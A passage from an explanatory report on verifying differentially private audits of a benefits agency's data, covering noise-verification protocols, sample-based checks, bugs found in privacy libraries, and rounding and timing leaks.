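| Task | Risk if the developer does it | Risk if the auditor does it |
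|---|---|---|
| Setting the total ε | Noise hides the findings | Answers expose claimants |
| Running the mechanism | It answers from a doctored log | The auditor reads the raw log |
| Drawing the noise | It picks noise that favours it | The auditor subtracts the noise |
| Keeping the ledger | It declares the budget spent too early | The auditor leaves out queries |

In the cases described earlier, the companies did some of these tasks themselves: LinkedIn set the privacy budgets, and Meta adds its own noise.

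A developer can hide a problem by adding excess noise without breaking the privacy guarantee, because differential privacy sets a minimum amount of noise but no maximum. Suppose the regulator wants a 95% chance of detecting 100 extra wrong flags from one count, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. With Laplace noise, this requires an ε of at least 0.046, since a smaller ε means more noise. The audit agreement should therefore specify a minimum accuracy as well as a maximum privacy loss.

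A developer can also set ε too high, which weakens its users' privacy. *GPM* (Sun and He, 2025) cites a case that became public in 2017, in which earlier versions of Apple's macOS collected data with privacy budgets so large that the guarantee was effectively meaningless.

The record of privacy budget use is the easiest part to check. A privacy filter uses only the privacy parameters to decide whether to allow a query, so the operator can publish how much of the budget each query uses and anyone can recalculate what remains. A developer then can't falsely claim that the budget has run out, although it could still let a friendly auditor use up a shared budget.

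Publishing the type and size of the noise lets the auditor calculate margins of error and run some checks. In the ledger's first round, the 20 counts form ten pairs, each with one count for claimants with a given fact and one for those without it. Each pair should add up to the same total, apart from noise with a standard deviation of 212. If the sums vary much more than this, the mechanism is adding more noise than declared. This check is post-processing, so it uses no privacy budget. But it wouldn't detect the agency moving 300 wrong flags from one count in a pair to the other, because the sum wouldn't change.

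A trusted operator could prevent this, but would have to see the raw log. To avoid relying on a single operator, a system can split each record into random-looking shares and send them to different servers. No server can read a record from its own share, but together the servers can compute a count. Each server must add enough noise to protect the records by itself, in case the others add none, so with two servers the standard deviation of the noise is about 1.4 times what it would be with one trusted operator.

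### Proof of honest noise

A developer that publishes a suspiciously favourable count can blame the noise added for privacy. It can't reveal the noise to show that it didn't cheat, because anyone could then subtract the noise and recover the exact count. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) solves this problem with a protocol in which the developer proves that it drew the noise correctly without revealing it.

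The protocol uses cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A commitment hides a value, but whoever made it can't change the value later. The noise is the sum of many fair coin flips, which has nearly the shape of Gaussian noise once the expected number of heads is subtracted. For each coin, the protocol goes as follows:

1. The developer secretly chooses 0 or 1, commits to it, and proves that the envelope contains one of these two values.
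2. The developer and the auditor jointly flip a public coin. Each commits to a random number before either reveals theirs, so neither can control the result.
3. If the public coin shows 1, the developer switches its secret bit. Otherwise, it keeps the bit.

The final bit is random even if the developer chose its secret bit dishonestly, because the public coin was flipped after that choice. The auditor knows the public coin but not the secret bit, so it cannot work out the final bit. The developer adds all the final bits to the true count and publishes the sum.

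The auditor can check this sum without opening any of the individual commitments, because multiplying them produces a commitment to the sum of their contents. If the developer changed the sum, it wouldn't match that combined commitment.

In a test with a million records and 262,144 coins, which produce noise with a standard deviation of 256, the whole process took about 19 seconds, not counting communication. At this speed, 54 counts would take about 17 minutes. The number of coins grows with 1/ε², so the process slows quickly as privacy gets stronger. *VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) reports that a single count with ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ takes more than 30 minutes.

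Their own method generates a whole-number version of Laplace noise one binary digit at a time. Each digit is a biased coin flip, and doubling the size of the noise requires only about one more digit. The developer can create the proof 50 to about 4 million times faster than with Biswas and Cormode's method, and the speedup is largest when ε is small.

Biswas and Cormode prove that every such system must assume some limit on computing power, because no protocol can stop both a developer with unlimited computing power from cheating and an auditor with unlimited computing power from learning the secret.

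The proof also depends on the data. In Biswas and Cormode's protocol, the people in the dataset publish commitments to their own data, so the developer can't leave anyone out. In the benefits audit, the agency writes the log. The agency could commit to each record when a caseworker closes the claim, which would stop it from changing the log after seeing the regulator's queries, but a record that was false from the start would still pass every check.

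### Checking answers against a separate sample

A regulator with its own sample of claims can test the answers directly. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) gives a method for someone with little data to check an analysis that an untrusted party ran on much more data. The untrusted party publishes its answers to k adaptive queries, and the checker compares them with a fresh sample.

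The number of records needed to answer k adaptive queries grows roughly with √k, but the number needed to check the answers grows only with log k. Checking takes fewer records because the queries and answers are all final before the checker looks at the fresh sample, so they count as a fixed list. To estimate 54 shares to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the regulator would need about 1,540 claims, and for 1,000 shares, about 2,120. Ngo and Kim show that the check itself can be differentially private with only a modest increase in sample size.

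The regulator needs a source of claims that the agency doesn't control, such as claimants the regulator contacts directly. The check would expose large distortions but not small ones. If the agency hid every wrong flag in a group of 500 out of 100,000 claimants, the share would change by at most half a percentage point. The regulator would also need a new sample if the agency could revise rejected answers and try again, because the old sample would then be a reused holdout.

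### Mistakes in privacy software

Cryptographic proofs show that a program ran as written, not that its design was correct. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 open-source libraries for differential privacy and found 13 faults that violated the privacy guarantee. In *Research post*, Erb and Fitzsimons explain that such faults are rarely in the basic noise functions and usually in the code that prepares the data, calculates the sensitivity and chooses the amount of noise.

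The researchers' test runs a program on two neighbouring datasets. It records every noisy result from the first run and reuses those results in the second instead of drawing new noise. The program should then behave identically outside the noise functions, so any difference means that private data has leaked into another step. The test also compares the values that enter each noise function. For example, if a program doubles a count before adding noise, one extra record changes the value by 2. If the program declares a sensitivity of 1, it adds only half the noise it needs.

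The table gives some of the faults and the general remedy for each.

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity too low | SmartNoise SDK limited extreme values, then used the original data | Use only the limited data |
| No noise | Synthcity's noise scale could become zero at one setting | Reject such settings |
| Uncounted privacy loss | MOSTLY AI could run two noisy computations but count only one | Charge for both |
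| Exact data in an unprotected step | Opacus used the exact size of the dataset | Use a public or noisy size |

Failing to enforce a limit on individual payments can seriously weaken privacy. Suppose the regulator asks for the total of all benefit payments, and the mechanism is designed to cap each person's payment at €10,000. For ε = 0.5, it adds Laplace noise with a scale of €20,000. If the software doesn't apply the cap and one claimant received €1 million, that person's actual ε is 50 instead of 0.5.

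The Opacus fault involves the definition of neighbouring datasets. If the guarantee covers adding or removing a record, the exact number of records is private. Erb and Fitzsimons say confusion over this definition caused a surprising number of the problems.

Software faults can also hurt the auditor, even when nobody intends to obstruct the audit. SmartNoise SQL includes a counter for the total privacy loss, but its formula was missing a logarithm. The counter therefore relied on looser upper bounds on the loss than necessary, which could end an audit early.

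Cebere and colleagues also tested how ten implementations handled infinite values and "not a number", a code for undefined results. Seven had problems. Such values can get past the limits on extreme data because any comparison with "not a number" is false. A mechanism should remove them or report an error before it uses any privacy budget.

The researchers found no privacy violations in the parts they tested of OpenDP, JAX Privacy, PipelineDP and Google's library. But that result applies only to the datasets and program paths they tested, and they stopped examining each implementation once they found a fault. According to Erb and Fitzsimons, several projects, some with faults and some without, have agreed to run the tests automatically whenever their code changes.

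### Leaks through digits and timing

Even a correct formula for adding noise can leak information when run on a computer. The theory of Laplace and Gaussian noise assumes numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round them. As a result, the possible outputs for a true count of 1,200 can differ slightly from those for 1,199, and the last digits of the answer may reveal which count is the true one.

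In *Are We There Yet?* (2021), Jin, McMurtry and colleagues exploited this weakness in several widely used systems. Their attack on DP-SGD, the standard method for training models privately, succeeded up to 92.56% of the time.

Developers of major privacy libraries have responded to the rounding problem with updates that obscure the last digits. Noise in whole numbers avoids the problem, but Jin and colleagues found that it can leak through timing. If the software takes longer to draw some noise values than others, an observer who measures the delay learns something about the noise and can partly remove it. One such attack on noisy sums succeeded up to 99.65% of the time. Jin and colleagues describe their countermeasures as partial. Sending each answer at a fixed time, as a mechanism might already do to protect the model, also stops this leak.

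Sun and He prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone could plant a weakness in the noise software that no practical test of its outputs would detect. They recommend open-source software, whose code outsiders can inspect, together with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Formal verification often requires developers to rewrite their programs in a specialised language, which is a major obstacle for large existing systems. An audit service that offers only counts and rates would have much less code to rewrite.
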